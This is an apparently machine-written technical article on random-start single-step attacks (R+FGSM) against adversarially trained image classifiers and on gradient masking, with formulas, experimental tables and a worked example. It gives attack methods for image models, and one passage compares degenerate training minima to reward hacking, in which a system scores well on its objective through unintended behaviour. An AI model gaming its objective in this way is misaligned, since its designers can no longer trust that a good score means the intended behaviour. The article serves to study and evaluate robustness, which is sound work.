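# Random-start single-step attacks (R+FGSM) on adversarially trained networks, and the question of gradient masking

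## What are single-step attacks, and why were networks trained against them?

R+FGSM attacks an image classifier by moving an image a small random distance and then taking one step along the gradient of the classifier's loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the older attack it is named after, takes only the gradient step. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) introduced R+FGSM in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* and used it to show that some neural networks trained against one-step attacks were much more vulnerable than they had appeared in tests. Researchers had trained networks against one-step attacks partly because these attacks required little computation, and partly because of an argument about security that looked sound in 2016.

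### Adversarial examples and attackers

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. The alteration can be too small for a person to notice. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) point out in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that networks misclassify adversarial images far more often than images with ordinary noise, even when the noise is much larger than the adversarial alteration.

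To compare attacks, researchers fix how far an attacker may go. The usual rule is a perturbation budget ε. If $x$ is the original image and $x^{adv}$ the altered one, the rule is

$$\|x^{adv} - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,$$

where the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The attacker may change every pixel at once, but none of them by more than ε, so the permitted images fill a box around $x$. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, Kurakin and colleagues kept ε at 16 or below on the usual 0–255 scale, since people see such a change as slight noise if they see it at all. On MNIST, a set of small and nearly black-and-white images of handwritten digits, budgets run to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The budget is a convention, and real attackers need not respect it. When Tramèr and colleagues turned MNIST digits by 20 degrees before attacking them,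 a network that held up well against ordinary attacks within the budget fell to 65% accuracy.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker, as Tramèr and colleagues define the term, has the training algorithm, the architecture, the training data, the random numbers used in training and the finished parameters, and can therefore compute the network's gradients. A black-box attacker lacks the parameters but can train another network, attack it, and submit the resulting adversarial examples to the target. This is a transfer attack, and it works because different networks tend to misclassify the same adversarial examples. Some black-box attackers can also query the target and observe its answers. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) used 800 queries to train a substitute for a digit classifier hosted by Amazon. The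 Amazon model then misclassified 96% of the adversarial examples they computed on the substitute with ε = 0.3.

### One gradient or many

A white-box attacker wants the point in the box where the network's loss is highest. The attack uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, whereas ordinary training uses the gradient with respect to the network's weights. Computing the gradient for the attack takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

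FGSM uses a single such gradient. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) derived it by treating the loss as linear around $x$. Write $L(x, y)$ for the loss on image $x$ with true class $y$, and $g$ for its gradient at $x$. For a small change δ,

$$L(x+\delta, y) \approx L(x, y) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i .$$

Each pixel contributes its own term to the sum, so the best the attacker can do is to push every pixel to the limit of the budget, up where $g_i$ is positive and down where it is negative:

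$$x^{adv}_{FGSM} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y)).$$

Under the approximation, the loss rises by $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. Because an image has many pixels, invisible changes to each can add up to a large increase in the loss. For logistic regression, the method finds the exact worst point in the box. One such model, which told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error, had 99% error under attack at ε = 0.25. For a deep network, the method assumes that the loss keeps rising in the direction in which it rises at $x$, and R+FGSM exists because that assumption can fail.

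On ImageNet, FGSM often produces dull mistakes, such as one breed of sled dog for another. Kurakin and colleagues therefore aimed at the class to which the network gives the lowest probability, $y_{LL}$. The one-step version of this attack, Step-LL, lowers the loss for that class, hence the minus sign:

$$x^{adv}_{LL} = x - \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y_{LL})).$$

Both formulas have multi-step versions, which replace the one long step by several short ones of size α and recompute the gradient after each:

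$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big), \qquad x_0 = x.$$

Here the projection Π clips any pixel outside the box to the nearest permitted value. This is I-FGSM, and Iter-LL is the same procedure aimed at the least likely class. Because the attack computes each gradient at the current point, it can follow a curved loss surface. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made standard, uses the same update but starts from a point drawn uniformly at random from the box.

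| Attack | Starting point | Gradients for each image |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, Step-LL | the image itself | 1 |
| I-FGSM, Iter-LL | the image itself | 20 at ε = 16 in the ImageNet experiments of Kurakin and colleagues |
| PGD | a random point in the box | 7 for training on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), 40 on MNIST |

The most computationally intensive attack that Mądry and colleagues ran on MNIST took 100 steps from each of 20 random starts, or 2,000 gradients for one image. The extra computation makes attacks more effective. An ordinary ImageNet network misclassifies roughly two in three images attacked with FGSM, and more than 99 in 100 attacked with Iter-LL.

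### Training as a contest between attacker and network

Adversarial training means training a network on attacked inputs with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues state its aim as a min-max problem over the network's parameters θ:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big].$$

The attacker's task is the inner maximisation, and the trainer's is the outer minimisation. If the inner maximum is small for an image, no change within the budget can fool the network on that image. But nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a deep network, so trainers use an attack instead, and the loss it reaches is at most the maximum. Reducing the attack's loss therefore doesn't guarantee a small maximum, and it helps only while the attack still finds losses close to the maximum.

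The first researchers to train on adversarial examples found them with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, which took so much computation inside the training loop that their experiments stayed small. FGSM was fast enough to remove this limit. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to train on MNIST, giving half the weight in their loss to clean images and half to FGSM images, which they recomputed as the network changed. The error rate on FGSM examples at ε = 0.25 fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained with random noise of the same size instead of the gradient step, the error rate stayed at 86% or above. Noise is a very poor attack because random changes to many pixels mostly cancel out in their effect on the loss.

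According to Mądry and colleagues, earlier authors also took the shortcut because the loss of a deep network is far from concave, which led them to conclude that the inner problem was intractable. They settled for a linear approximation, which leads to FGSM. Mądry and colleagues found that PGD solved the inner problem rather well in practice on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but they published in June 2017, after the main ImageNet experiment.

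### The ImageNet experiment

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) describe that experiment in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. They applied adversarial training to Inception v3, an image classifier from Google, using 50 machines that each processed 32 images at a time. In every group of 32, they replaced 16 images with adversarial versions built from the network's current weights, and counted each of these as 0.3 of a clean image in the loss. They drew a separate ε for each adversarial image, up to a maximum of 16, because networks trained at one fixed ε resisted only that ε. Training ran for about 150,000 steps, the first 10,000 on clean images only.

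These figures imply about 112 million adversarial images in a single run, which would require 112 million extra gradients with a one-step attack and more than two billion with a 20-step attack. Kurakin and colleagues tried training on multi-step attacks and reported that it took a lot of computation, brought no robustness and reduced accuracy on clean images. They thought that much larger networks might be necessary.

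Kurakin and colleagues recommended training on Step-LL, or on a step towards a random class, instead of FGSM because of an effect they called label leaking. A network trained on FGSM images classified 76.6% of clean images correctly, but 88.7% of images attacked with FGSM at ε = 8. The FGSM formula contains the true class $y$, and they believed that one step of fixed size is simple and predictable enough for the network to learn to infer the class from the perturbation. In their experiments the effect disappeared when the attack either did not use the true class or took many steps. Step-LL uses only the network's own prediction, and a network trained on it classified 77.3% of clean images correctly and 73.4% of images attacked with Step-LL at ε = 8.

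*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) gives a different explanation. It reports label leaking even from attacks built without the true label, and attributes it to the gradients. After one-step training, the gradients at a clean image and at its attacked version became slightly negatively correlated for some small values of ε, so a step meant to raise the loss could lower it. If this is right, avoiding the true label does not fix the underlying problem, which is that the network's gradient no longer reliably indicates where the loss is high.

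Adversarial training with Step-LL made Inception v3 much more accurate under the same attack. At ε = 16, the ordinary network classified 29.5% of images correctly under Step-LL and the adversarially trained one 73.9%, while accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point. The trained network was still vulnerable to iterative white-box attacks. Under Iter-LL at the same ε, it classified only 1.5% of images correctly, compared with 0.7% for the ordinary network.

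### Why this looked like security against black-box attackers

Kurakin and colleagues had some reason to think the failure against multi-step attacks mattered less than it seemed. They computed adversarial examples on one undefended network, kept those that fooled it, and counted how many also fooled another. At ε = 16, between 47% and 59% of FGSM examples also fooled the second network, compared with 30% to 46% of I-FGSM examples and 9% to 15% of Iter-LL examples. They suggested that multi-step attacks may overfit to the parameters of the network they are computed on.

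Given these two findings, a black-box attacker seems to have no effective attack. The trained network resists one-step attacks, which transfer well, and the multi-step attacks that break it transfer badly. Kurakin and colleagues concluded that the poor transfer of multi-step attacks gives "indirect robustness against black box adversarial attacks".

The evidence for poor transfer was weaker than the 9% to 15% suggests. Across all the attacked images, including those that had failed to fool the source network, FGSM caused errors on 45% to 55% and I-FGSM on 40% to 51%, only slightly less. Only Iter-LL did much worse, at 27% to 35%, when a network already gets about 22% of images wrong without any attack. The other half of the argument had a more serious weakness. The trained network had resisted one-step attacks computed from its own gradients, and the argument assumed it would also resist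 those computed from another network's gradients, which a black-box attacker would use. The transfer experiments hadn't tested this, because they involved only undefended networks.

### Gradient masking

That assumption could fail because of a problem already known as gradient masking. The survey *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), describes defences that make a model's output very smooth very close to the training points. The gradients there are close to zero, so an attacker cannot use them to choose a search direction, but adversarial examples still exist slightly further away. They argue that a transfer attack gets around any such defence because it uses the gradients of a substitute network, which the defence does not affect. Later papers use the term more broadly. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022)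 applies it to any network whose gradients are not useful for finding adversarial examples, whether or not the designers intended this.

Defensive distillation was the standard case of gradient masking. The defender trains one network, then trains a second on the first one's class probabilities instead of hard yes-or-no labels. In the tests in Papernot and colleagues' black-box paper, FGSM computed directly on the distilled network mostly failed, while FGSM computed on an undistilled substitute succeeded at every setting of the defence they tried. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), an attempt to repair the method, accepts that distillation had destroyed the gradients on which attacks like FGSM depend and had left the model's errors in place.

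Adversarial training looked like a different sort of defence, since it trains the network to classify attacked images correctly and is not designed to flatten anything. Yet small signs of the same pattern had been in print since 2014. Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network had 17.9% error on FGSM examples made from its own gradients and 19.6% on examples made from the original, undefended network. Papernot and colleagues' black-box paper reports a much larger gap. They trained an MNIST network on FGSM examples at ε = 0.15 and attacked it at ε = 0.3. Attacks using the network's own gradients succeeded 10% of the time, and attacks using a substitute network's gradients succeeded 39% of the time. When they trained at ε = 0.3, both rates fell to about 1%, and they concluded that training on larger perturbations does stop the black-box attack. On ImageNet, however, Tramèr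 and colleagues found that networks trained with Step-LL at budgets of up to 16 also made more errors on one-step attacks made from other networks than on those made from their own gradients.

The best white-box attack cannot be weaker than the best black-box attack, because a white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows and can always ignore the target's parameters and use an attack computed on another network. If one step along a network's own gradient does less harm than a step of the same size along another network's gradient, then adversarial examples exist within the allowed perturbation range, but the network's own gradient does not lead to them.

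## How can training make a network's gradients misleading?

Adversarial training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss on attacked images. A one-step attack moves each pixel in a direction set by the loss gradient, which depends on those same weights. Training can therefore lower the loss either by making the network classify harmful images correctly or by changing the gradient so that the attack produces harmless images. Tramèr and colleagues argued that both satisfy the training objective equally well, then measured trained networks to see which had happened.

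### Two ways to reach a low loss

Single-step training puts the FGSM point in place of the worst point in the min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ L(\theta, x^{adv}_{FGSM}, y) \Big].$$

The loss cannot be negative, so any weights that bring this average down to zero are a global minimum, meaning that no other weights do better. Tramèr and colleagues describe two very different kinds of network that qualify. In a robust network the loss is low everywhere in the box, and the attack finds a low loss because there is nothing else to find:

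$$L(\theta, x^{adv}_{FGSM}, y) \approx \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx 0.$$

In the other kind of network the loss is still high somewhere in the box, but the attack does not get there:

$$L(\theta, x^{adv}_{FGSM}, y) \ll \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

They call this a degenerate minimum. The first version of their paper describes it more concretely as an undefended network, except that its gradient points in a harmless direction.

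A small change in the loss near an image can make the gradient misleading. Suppose an image has one pixel and the attacker can change it by at most 1. The loss stays near 0 if the attacker lowers the pixel but climbs to 3 if the attacker raises it by 1. The slope at the image is slightly positive, so FGSM raises the pixel by 1 and finds the maximum. Now suppose the loss changes slightly, and only within 0.05 of the image, so that the slope at the image becomes negative. FGSM then lowers the pixel by 1, and the training loss falls from 3 to nearly 0, even though the maximum is still 3.

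FGSM is particularly exposed to this, because it measures the slope at one point and then takes the longest step available. For a function $f$, the error of the linear approximation is

$$|f(x+\delta) - f(x) - \langle \nabla_x f(x), \delta \rangle|,$$

and *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) links a smaller error to a shorter δ, measured by its ordinary Euclidean length. By that measure, an FGSM step is as long as the box allows.

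Tramèr and colleagues attribute the problem to the network's parameters affecting both the minimisation and the maximisation. They compare the result to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective through behaviour its designer did not intend. Once the gradients produce images that are easy to classify, the attacked half of the training data contributes little to the loss, so little in the loss pushes the network away from this state. A much later experiment on CIFAR-10 fits this account. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) moved a network's weights in a straight line from a robust setting to one that had lost most of its robustness, and the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level throughout.

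Tramèr and colleagues claim that degenerate minima exist for families of networks with high expressive power, which can shape their loss separately around each training image. Logistic regression, for which FGSM is exact, can't do this. But the existence of a degenerate minimum does not show that training finds it, and a large network trained on ImageNet does not reach a global minimum of any kind. For example, v3adv, the Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues trained with Step-LL, misclassifies about 22% of clean images. The clean images in its training data don't rule out the degenerate solution, because an undefended network already does well on them. The claim about real networks is therefore that they end up closer to the degenerate solution than to the robust one, and only measurements can support it.

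### How much of the available loss one step finds

Tramèr and colleagues examined v3adv and a second network, IRv2adv, which they made by training the larger Inception ResNet v2 in the same way. They compared the losses that Step-LL and a multi-step attack produced on 1,000 random test images, for both these networks and their ordinary versions. For Inception v3 they also compared the directions of the two attacks and the size of the gradient.

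| Measurement | Inception v3 | v3adv | Inception ResNet v2 | IRv2adv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation ratio of Step-LL | 19% | 7% | 17% | 8% |
| Cosine between one-step and multi-step perturbations | 0.13 | 0.02 | not reported | not reported |
| Mean gradient norm | 0.10 | 0.17 | not reported | not reported |

Tramèr and colleagues describe the ratio loosely, writing that Step-LL gets "within 19% of the optimum loss" on ordinary Inception v3. The figure has to be the one-step loss as a share of the multi-step loss. Step-LL therefore produced about a fifth of the multi-step attack's loss on the ordinary network, and about a fourteenth on v3adv. Read literally, the wording means that the attack reached 81% of the maximum on the ordinary network, and a change to 7% would then mean that adversarial training had made the attack better, which is the opposite of what they conclude. The true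 maximum may be higher than the multi-step loss, in which case the one-step attack reached an even smaller share of it.

Step-LL makes ordinary Inception v3 misclassify about 70% of images, even though it finds only 19% of the loss. The loss keeps growing long after a network has got an image wrong, so a low ratio doesn't mean that an attack causes few mistakes. Their remark that Step-LL is "a good candidate for adversarial training" is therefore more reasonable than the ratio suggests.

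The cosine between two perturbations is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. ImageNet images have so many pixel values that two unrelated perturbations have a cosine very close to 0. The ordinary network's 0.13 is therefore a weak but real resemblance, and at 0.02 most of it is gone. The contrast can be much sharper on a smaller dataset. In Pan's CIFAR-10 experiment, the cosine between the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.82 to 0.00 within 100 batches of training.

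### A bent loss, not a flat one

Adversarial training might have shrunk the gradients, as defensive distillation had. Tramèr and colleagues considered this explanation, which they called gradient smoothing, in the appendix to the first version of their paper. The gradient norms in the table count against it. The average norm rose on ImageNet and hardly changed on MNIST, going from 0.12 to 0.11. The norm varies a lot between images (the standard deviation for v3adv was 0.23, more than the mean), so some images may still have tiny gradients, but the averages are hard to reconcile with a general flattening of the loss. The larger gradient on v3adv suggests that one step should raise the loss by more than before, but it does less damage.

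What remains is a loss that changes direction soon after the attack leaves the image. To make this visible, Tramèr and colleagues drew the loss of v3adv as a surface over a flat grid of altered images,

$$x^* = x + \varepsilon_1 \cdot g + \varepsilon_2 \cdot g^{\perp},$$

where $g$ is the sign of v3adv's own gradient at the image and $g^{\perp}$ is a direction at right angles to it. They took $g^{\perp}$ from an attack on a separate network, Inception v4, and chose it because it was adversarial. Each point on the grid is one altered image, and the height of the surface is the loss there. Close to the original image the surface bends sharply. The slope at the image describes the loss only in this small neighbourhood, and it is a bad guide to the larger values of ε that the budget allows.

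Such plots cover only two of a great many directions, for a handful of images. The MNIST plots in the paper's first version used three images picked from those on which a transfer attack was known to succeed. The plots help show what kind of failure is involved, but not how common it is.

The same curvature may also show in results that Kurakin and colleagues had already published for their main experiment. If the loss kept rising along the gradient, a longer step would do more harm. But their adversarially trained network classified 73.5% of images correctly under Step-LL at ε = 2, 74.0% at ε = 4 and 74.5% at ε = 8, before falling back slightly at ε = 16. One percentage point isn't much, but they tested on 50,000 images, and their method of drawing ε during training favoured small values, so the network was if anything trained more on short steps. The ordinary network's accuracy was about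 two points higher at ε = 16 than at ε = 8, so the linear approximation fails there too, but only for long steps.

Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, later observed the curvature appear during training. They trained a large network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM and compared its average loss under FGSM and PGD. At ε = 8/255, the two losses were close after 4,000 training iterations, but by iteration 60,000 the loss was much higher under PGD. The network's outputs on FGSM images and on multi-step images began to diverge after about 8,000 iterations. Vivek and Babu also plotted loss surfaces, using random noise for the second direction instead of a known adversarial one. The surfaces were smooth early in training and sharply curved near the image later.

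In the same tests on a network trained with PGD, the gap stayed small and the surface stayed smooth throughout. That network's average loss also rose steadily with the size of an FGSM step, whereas the FGSM-trained network's did not. The comparison separates the effect of the one-step attack from the effect of adversarial training in general. It also suggests that a network can learn from effective attacks at first and only later make them ineffective.

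For some images, the attack step lowers the loss instead of raising it. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes such images in single-step training.

### Has the network learned the attack, or spoiled it?

Overfitting could also explain most of these numbers. Step-LL might still produce harmful images, but v3adv might have learned to classify those particular images while remaining vulnerable to all others. The approximation ratio would still be low, because Step-LL would cause little loss and a multi-step attack would cause a lot. Tramèr and colleagues discussed this possibility in the appendix to the first version of their paper and tested it by moving attacked images between networks.

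They first attacked v3adv, which misclassified 26.6% of the Step-LL images made from its own gradients and about 36% of those made from Inception v4. Since v3adv gets about 22% of images wrong without any attack, Step-LL raised its error rate by fewer than 5 percentage points when the attacker had complete knowledge of it, and by about 14 when the attacker used a different network. Ordinary Inception v3 was, as expected, more vulnerable to Step-LL images made from its own gradients, misclassifying about 70% of them and 44% of those from Inception v4.

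Gradient masking would produce this pattern, but so could overfitting, because v3adv would do badly on images made from Inception v4 if they were unfamiliar. Testing images made from v3adv on an undefended network, which has never trained on them, distinguishes the two explanations. If the images are still harmful and v3adv has merely learned to recognise them, they should fool the undefended network about as well as other transferred images do. If they are harmless, the undefended network should also classify them easily. Tramèr and colleagues found that undefended networks also classified these images more easily, and concluded that training had made the attack itself worse.

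The simplest explanation that fits the transfer results in both directions is that misleading gradients weaken the attack on v3adv. Adversarial training might also leave a network with weaknesses that undefended networks don't share, so that images crafted on it would transfer poorly even if they worked well on the network itself. But the images crafted on v3adv don't work well on v3adv either, as the 7% ratio and the 26.6% error rate show.

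### Counting the directions that fool a network

Tramèr and colleagues asked whether one step succeeds and also how many separate directions around an image lead to a mistake. To answer the second question, they looked for sets of $k$ perturbations at right angles to one another, all within the budget, and counted those that fooled the network.

Under the linear approximation, a perturbation is promising if it agrees with the sign of the gradient on most pixels. Only one perturbation can agree on all of them, and any others at right angles to it have to compromise. Tramèr and colleagues proved that $k$ such perturbations, each moving every pixel by the same amount, cannot all have a cosine above $1/\sqrt{k}$ with the signed gradient. They then built sets that reach this limit from regular Hadamard matrices, which are square tables of +1s and −1s whose rows are at right angles and have equal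 sums. They repeated each row of the table until it covered the whole image, and used it to decide on which pixels to follow the gradient and on which to go against it. After a random shuffle of the pixels, each perturbation has an expected predicted gain of

$$\frac{\varepsilon \|g\|_1}{\sqrt{k}},$$

where $g$ is now the gradient itself and $\|g\|_1$ the sum of the absolute values of its entries. With 16 directions, each should raise the loss by a quarter as much as FGSM would.

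The counts for v3adv were bimodal, meaning that images tended to have either few such directions or many. An average over the test set hides this split, which is consistent with training having made the gradient misleading on some images and left it usable on others. However, a low count is ambiguous because the method builds its directions from the network's own gradient, so it will find few of them both where the network is robust and where the gradient is misleading.

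### MNIST, and two networks that behaved differently

Tramèr and colleagues repeated the main tests on MNIST with four small architectures. A, B and C are convolutional networks, and D has four fully connected layers of 300 units each and an output layer. They trained each for 12 epochs, or passes through the data, on FGSM images at ε = 0.3. To avoid label leaking, they gave FGSM the network's predicted class instead of the true one.

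| Architecture | Ratio after ordinary training | Ratio after FGSM training | Error on its own FGSM images | Highest error on another network's FGSM images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17% | 0% | 2.2% | 10.7% |
| B | 25% | 8% | 11.6% | 8.9% |
| B without input dropout | 23% | 1% | 4.3% | 17.9% |
| C | 25% | 0% | 3.7% | 29.3% |
| D | 49% | 16% | 25.5% | 32.1% |

Both columns of error rates are for the FGSM-trained networks. On A and C, the one-step attack produced almost none of the loss that was possible, and C's error rate was nearly eight times as high on images made using another network as on images made using C itself.

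D kept the highest ratio. Tramèr and colleagues found that this network was very close to linear, which leaves little room for sharp curvature around each image, so their argument about expressive power would predict this exception. Being nearly linear seems to have limited the damage but not prevented it. D's ratio still fell by two thirds, about as much in relative terms as Inception v3's, and adversarial images transferred from another network still fooled it more often than images made with its own gradients.

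B was the only trained network on which FGSM images made from its own gradients did more harm than images made from other networks. But its ratio of 8% is about the same as those of v3adv and IRv2adv, which Tramèr and colleagues count as degenerate. A low ratio is therefore not enough to diagnose gradient masking, and the diagnosis has to depend on the transfer test.

Input dropout, which deletes a random selection of pixels from each image during training, protected B. Without it, the same architecture behaved like A and C. Tramèr and colleagues believe that it works by making the attacked images more varied, and they compare it to training against a randomized one-step attack. However, it slowed B's training and helped the other architectures only marginally. They left it out of their ImageNet networks because other researchers had found that it considerably reduced accuracy on ImageNet.

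## How does R+FGSM work, and why should a random step help?

If training has distorted the loss near an image, an attacker can try computing the gradient elsewhere. R+FGSM first takes a random step, in the hope of reaching a point where the gradient is more useful. Tramèr and colleagues describe this as a way to "escape" the region around the image where the loss isn't smooth. The random step uses part of the perturbation budget, so it helps only if the gradient at the new point is much better than the gradient at the original image.

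### The algorithm

The attacker picks a noise size α smaller than ε, and then works as follows.

1. Draw a number from a standard normal distribution for each pixel value, and keep only its sign.
2. Move each pixel by α in the direction of its random sign. Call the result $x'$.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at $x'$.
4. Move each pixel by a further ε − α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
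5. Clip any pixel that has left the valid range of brightness.

As a formula, this is

$$x' = x + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\mathcal{N}(0, I)), \qquad x^{adv} = x' + (\varepsilon - \alpha) \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x'} L(x', y)).$$

Only the sign of each normally distributed number matters, so a fair coin toss for each pixel would work equally well. A pixel can move by α and then by ε − α, so its total change never exceeds ε, and the attacker doesn't need to project the result back into the ε-box. Like FGSM, the attack takes one gradient per image.

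Tramèr and colleagues called the attack RAND+FGSM in the first version of their paper and shortened the name later. R+Step-LL adds the same random step to Step-LL:

$$x^{adv} = x' - (\varepsilon - \alpha) \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x'} L(x', y_{LL})).$$

The ImageNet experiments used R+Step-LL with α = ε/2. The MNIST experiments in the first version of the paper used a much smaller share of the budget for noise, with α = 0.05 and ε = 0.3.

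The attack needs the target's gradient at $x'$, which normally makes it a white-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues note that a black-box attacker can also run R+FGSM if they can query the target and receive its confidence in each class, because they can estimate the gradient from small changes in those confidences. This doesn't work if the target returns only a class label.

### Where the pixels end up

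With α = ε/2, the random step and the gradient step are equally long. If they have the same sign at a pixel, the pixel changes by −ε or +ε, and if they have opposite signs, it returns to its original value. When the two signs are independent, a quarter of the pixels change by −ε, a quarter by +ε, and half don't change at all. FGSM changes every pixel by −ε or +ε, except where the gradient is exactly zero.

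For other values of α, a pixel that the two steps push in opposite directions ends up |ε − 2α| from its original value. In the MNIST setting, every pixel therefore moves by either 0.3 or 0.2.

The signs of the noise and the gradient are exactly independent if the gradient has the same sign everywhere in the box. Otherwise, independence is an approximation. For example, if the image is at a local minimum of the loss, the gradient at $x'$ tends to point away from the image, so its sign matches the noise's more often and fewer pixels return to their original values.

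### On a linear loss the random step is wasted

Suppose the loss really is linear in the box, with gradient $g$. If $s_i$ is the random sign for pixel $i$, R+FGSM raises the loss by

$$\alpha \sum_i g_i s_i + (\varepsilon - \alpha) \sum_i |g_i|.$$

Each random sign is as likely to be positive as negative, so the first sum averages to zero. The expected gain is $(\varepsilon - \alpha)\|g\|_1$, compared with $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$ for FGSM. With α = ε/2, the random step halves the expected gain.

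Random variation hardly changes this. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and if the gradient is equally large on all of them, the noise term has a standard deviation of $\alpha\|g\|_1/28$. For α = ε/2, the gain is then about 50% of FGSM's, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. R+FGSM would match FGSM only if all 784 random signs agreed with the gradient's.

FGSM finds the worst point in the box even when the loss isn't linear, as long as each entry of the gradient keeps its sign throughout the box, because the loss then rises steadily in the FGSM direction for every pixel. So when R+FGSM reaches a higher loss than FGSM on some image, the gradient must change sign for at least one pixel somewhere in the box. This makes R+FGSM useful as a test for curvature as well as an attack, since its random step uses up part of the perturbation budget and only curvature can make up for that.

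The curvature does not have to come from adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues found that the random step also helped against undefended ImageNet networks, and took this as a sign that the loss is generally less smooth near the data points. R+FGSM outperforming FGSM is therefore weak evidence of gradient masking by itself. The evidence is stronger when the margin is much larger on the adversarially trained network than on its undefended counterpart.

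The curvature can also be measured without running an attack. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* averages the cosine between the gradient at the image and the gradient at a random point in the box. This average, called gradient alignment, is 1 if the loss is linear in the box. The gradient at $x'$ is then the same as at the image, so the attacker learns nothing new by computing it.

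### A worked example with one pixel

Take an image with a single pixel, which the attacker can change by at most ε = 1, and write $z$ for the change. Let the loss be

$$L(z) = \begin{cases} 0.8 + 3(-0.1 - z) & z < -0.1 \\ 1 + 2z & -0.1 \le z \le 0.1 \\ 1.2 - 0.5(z - 0.1) & z > 0.1. \end{cases}$$

The loss is 1 at the image itself and rises to the right until $z$ = 0.1, where it reaches a small peak of 1.2 and then declines. To the left, the loss dips to 0.8 at $z$ = −0.1 and then climbs steeply to its true maximum of 3.5 at the edge of the box.

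| Attack | First move | Second move | Final $z$ | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | gradient, +1 | none | 1 | 0.75 |
| Two-step I-FGSM | gradient, +0.5 | gradient, −0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| R+FGSM (α = 0.5), noise upwards | noise, +0.5 | gradient, −0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| R+FGSM (α = 0.5), noise downwards | noise, −0.5 | gradient, −0.5 | −1 | 3.5 |

FGSM follows the slope at the image, overshoots the peak and ends with a lower loss than it started with. The two-step attack takes half a step in the same direction, where the slope has reversed, so its second step returns it to the original image. R+FGSM ends at 1.0 or 3.5 with equal chance, for a mean of 2.25.

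The two-step attack and R+FGSM differ only in their first half-step. The two-step attack follows the gradient, while R+FGSM moves in a random direction, which works better on average because the gradient at the image always points the wrong way. Tramèr and colleagues found the same ranking on v3adv, where R+Step-LL caused more errors than a two-step Iter-LL attack. In *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a review of attacks and defences, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) take that result as a further sign of gradient masking, since a random direction should not work better than the gradient.

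Adding more steps to I-FGSM doesn't help here. With steps of 0.5, it alternates between 0 and 0.5 forever. With very short steps, it climbs to the small peak and stays there, at a loss of around 1.2. It never goes left of the image because the loss at the image increases to the right.

The size of the random step matters too. If α = 0.05, both starting points still lie on the misleading slope, and R+FGSM ends at a loss of 0.75 or 0.8, hardly better than FGSM. If α = 0.2, both starting points are off the slope, and the attack ends at 3.5 after a downward random step and 2.3 after an upward one. The mean, 2.9, is better than the 2.25 at α = 0.5. The best random step is just large enough to get off the slope, because a larger one leaves less of the budget for the gradient step, but on a real network the attacker doesn't know how wide the slope is.

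R+FGSM takes a shorter gradient step than FGSM, but that can't account for its improvement over FGSM on the networks Tramèr and colleagues tested. A shorter step can help when FGSM overshoots. In the example, FGSM reaches a loss of 1.0 with a step of 0.5, but only 0.75 with the full step. In the first version of their paper, however, they ran FGSM with a step of only ε − α, and it was weaker than FGSM with the full step on every network.

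### Restarts, and images with many pixels

An attacker who can afford more gradients can repeat R+FGSM with fresh noise and keep the result with the highest loss. In the example, each attempt has an even chance of finding the maximum, so after $n$ attempts the expected loss is

$$3.5 - 2.5 \cdot (1/2)^n.$$

That is about 2.9 after two attempts and 3.4 after five. Two attempts use as many gradients as the two-step attack, which always ends at 1.0. Repeating FGSM doesn't help, because without randomness it gives the same answer every time.

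How much restarts help depends on how much the results vary between starting points. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images until the loss stopped rising. The final losses for each image were close together, with no extreme outliers, even though the final points were far apart. The tests covered ordinary and PGD-trained networks, and on these a second run of PGD rarely finds a much higher loss than the first. The one-pixel loss, by contrast, is deliberately uneven, and the result depends entirely on the starting point.

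The coin toss in the example is also slightly misleading about real images. Noise on a single pixel has an even chance of moving towards the maximum, but in a 784-pixel image a random step is almost at right angles to the gradient. It has the same Euclidean length as a gradient step of the same size α, but typically only about a twenty-eighth of that length lies along the gradient. The noise therefore moves the image well away from its original position in a direction that has little to do with the loss, rather than picking the right side by luck. The gradient computed there may no longer reflect the distortion around the original point.

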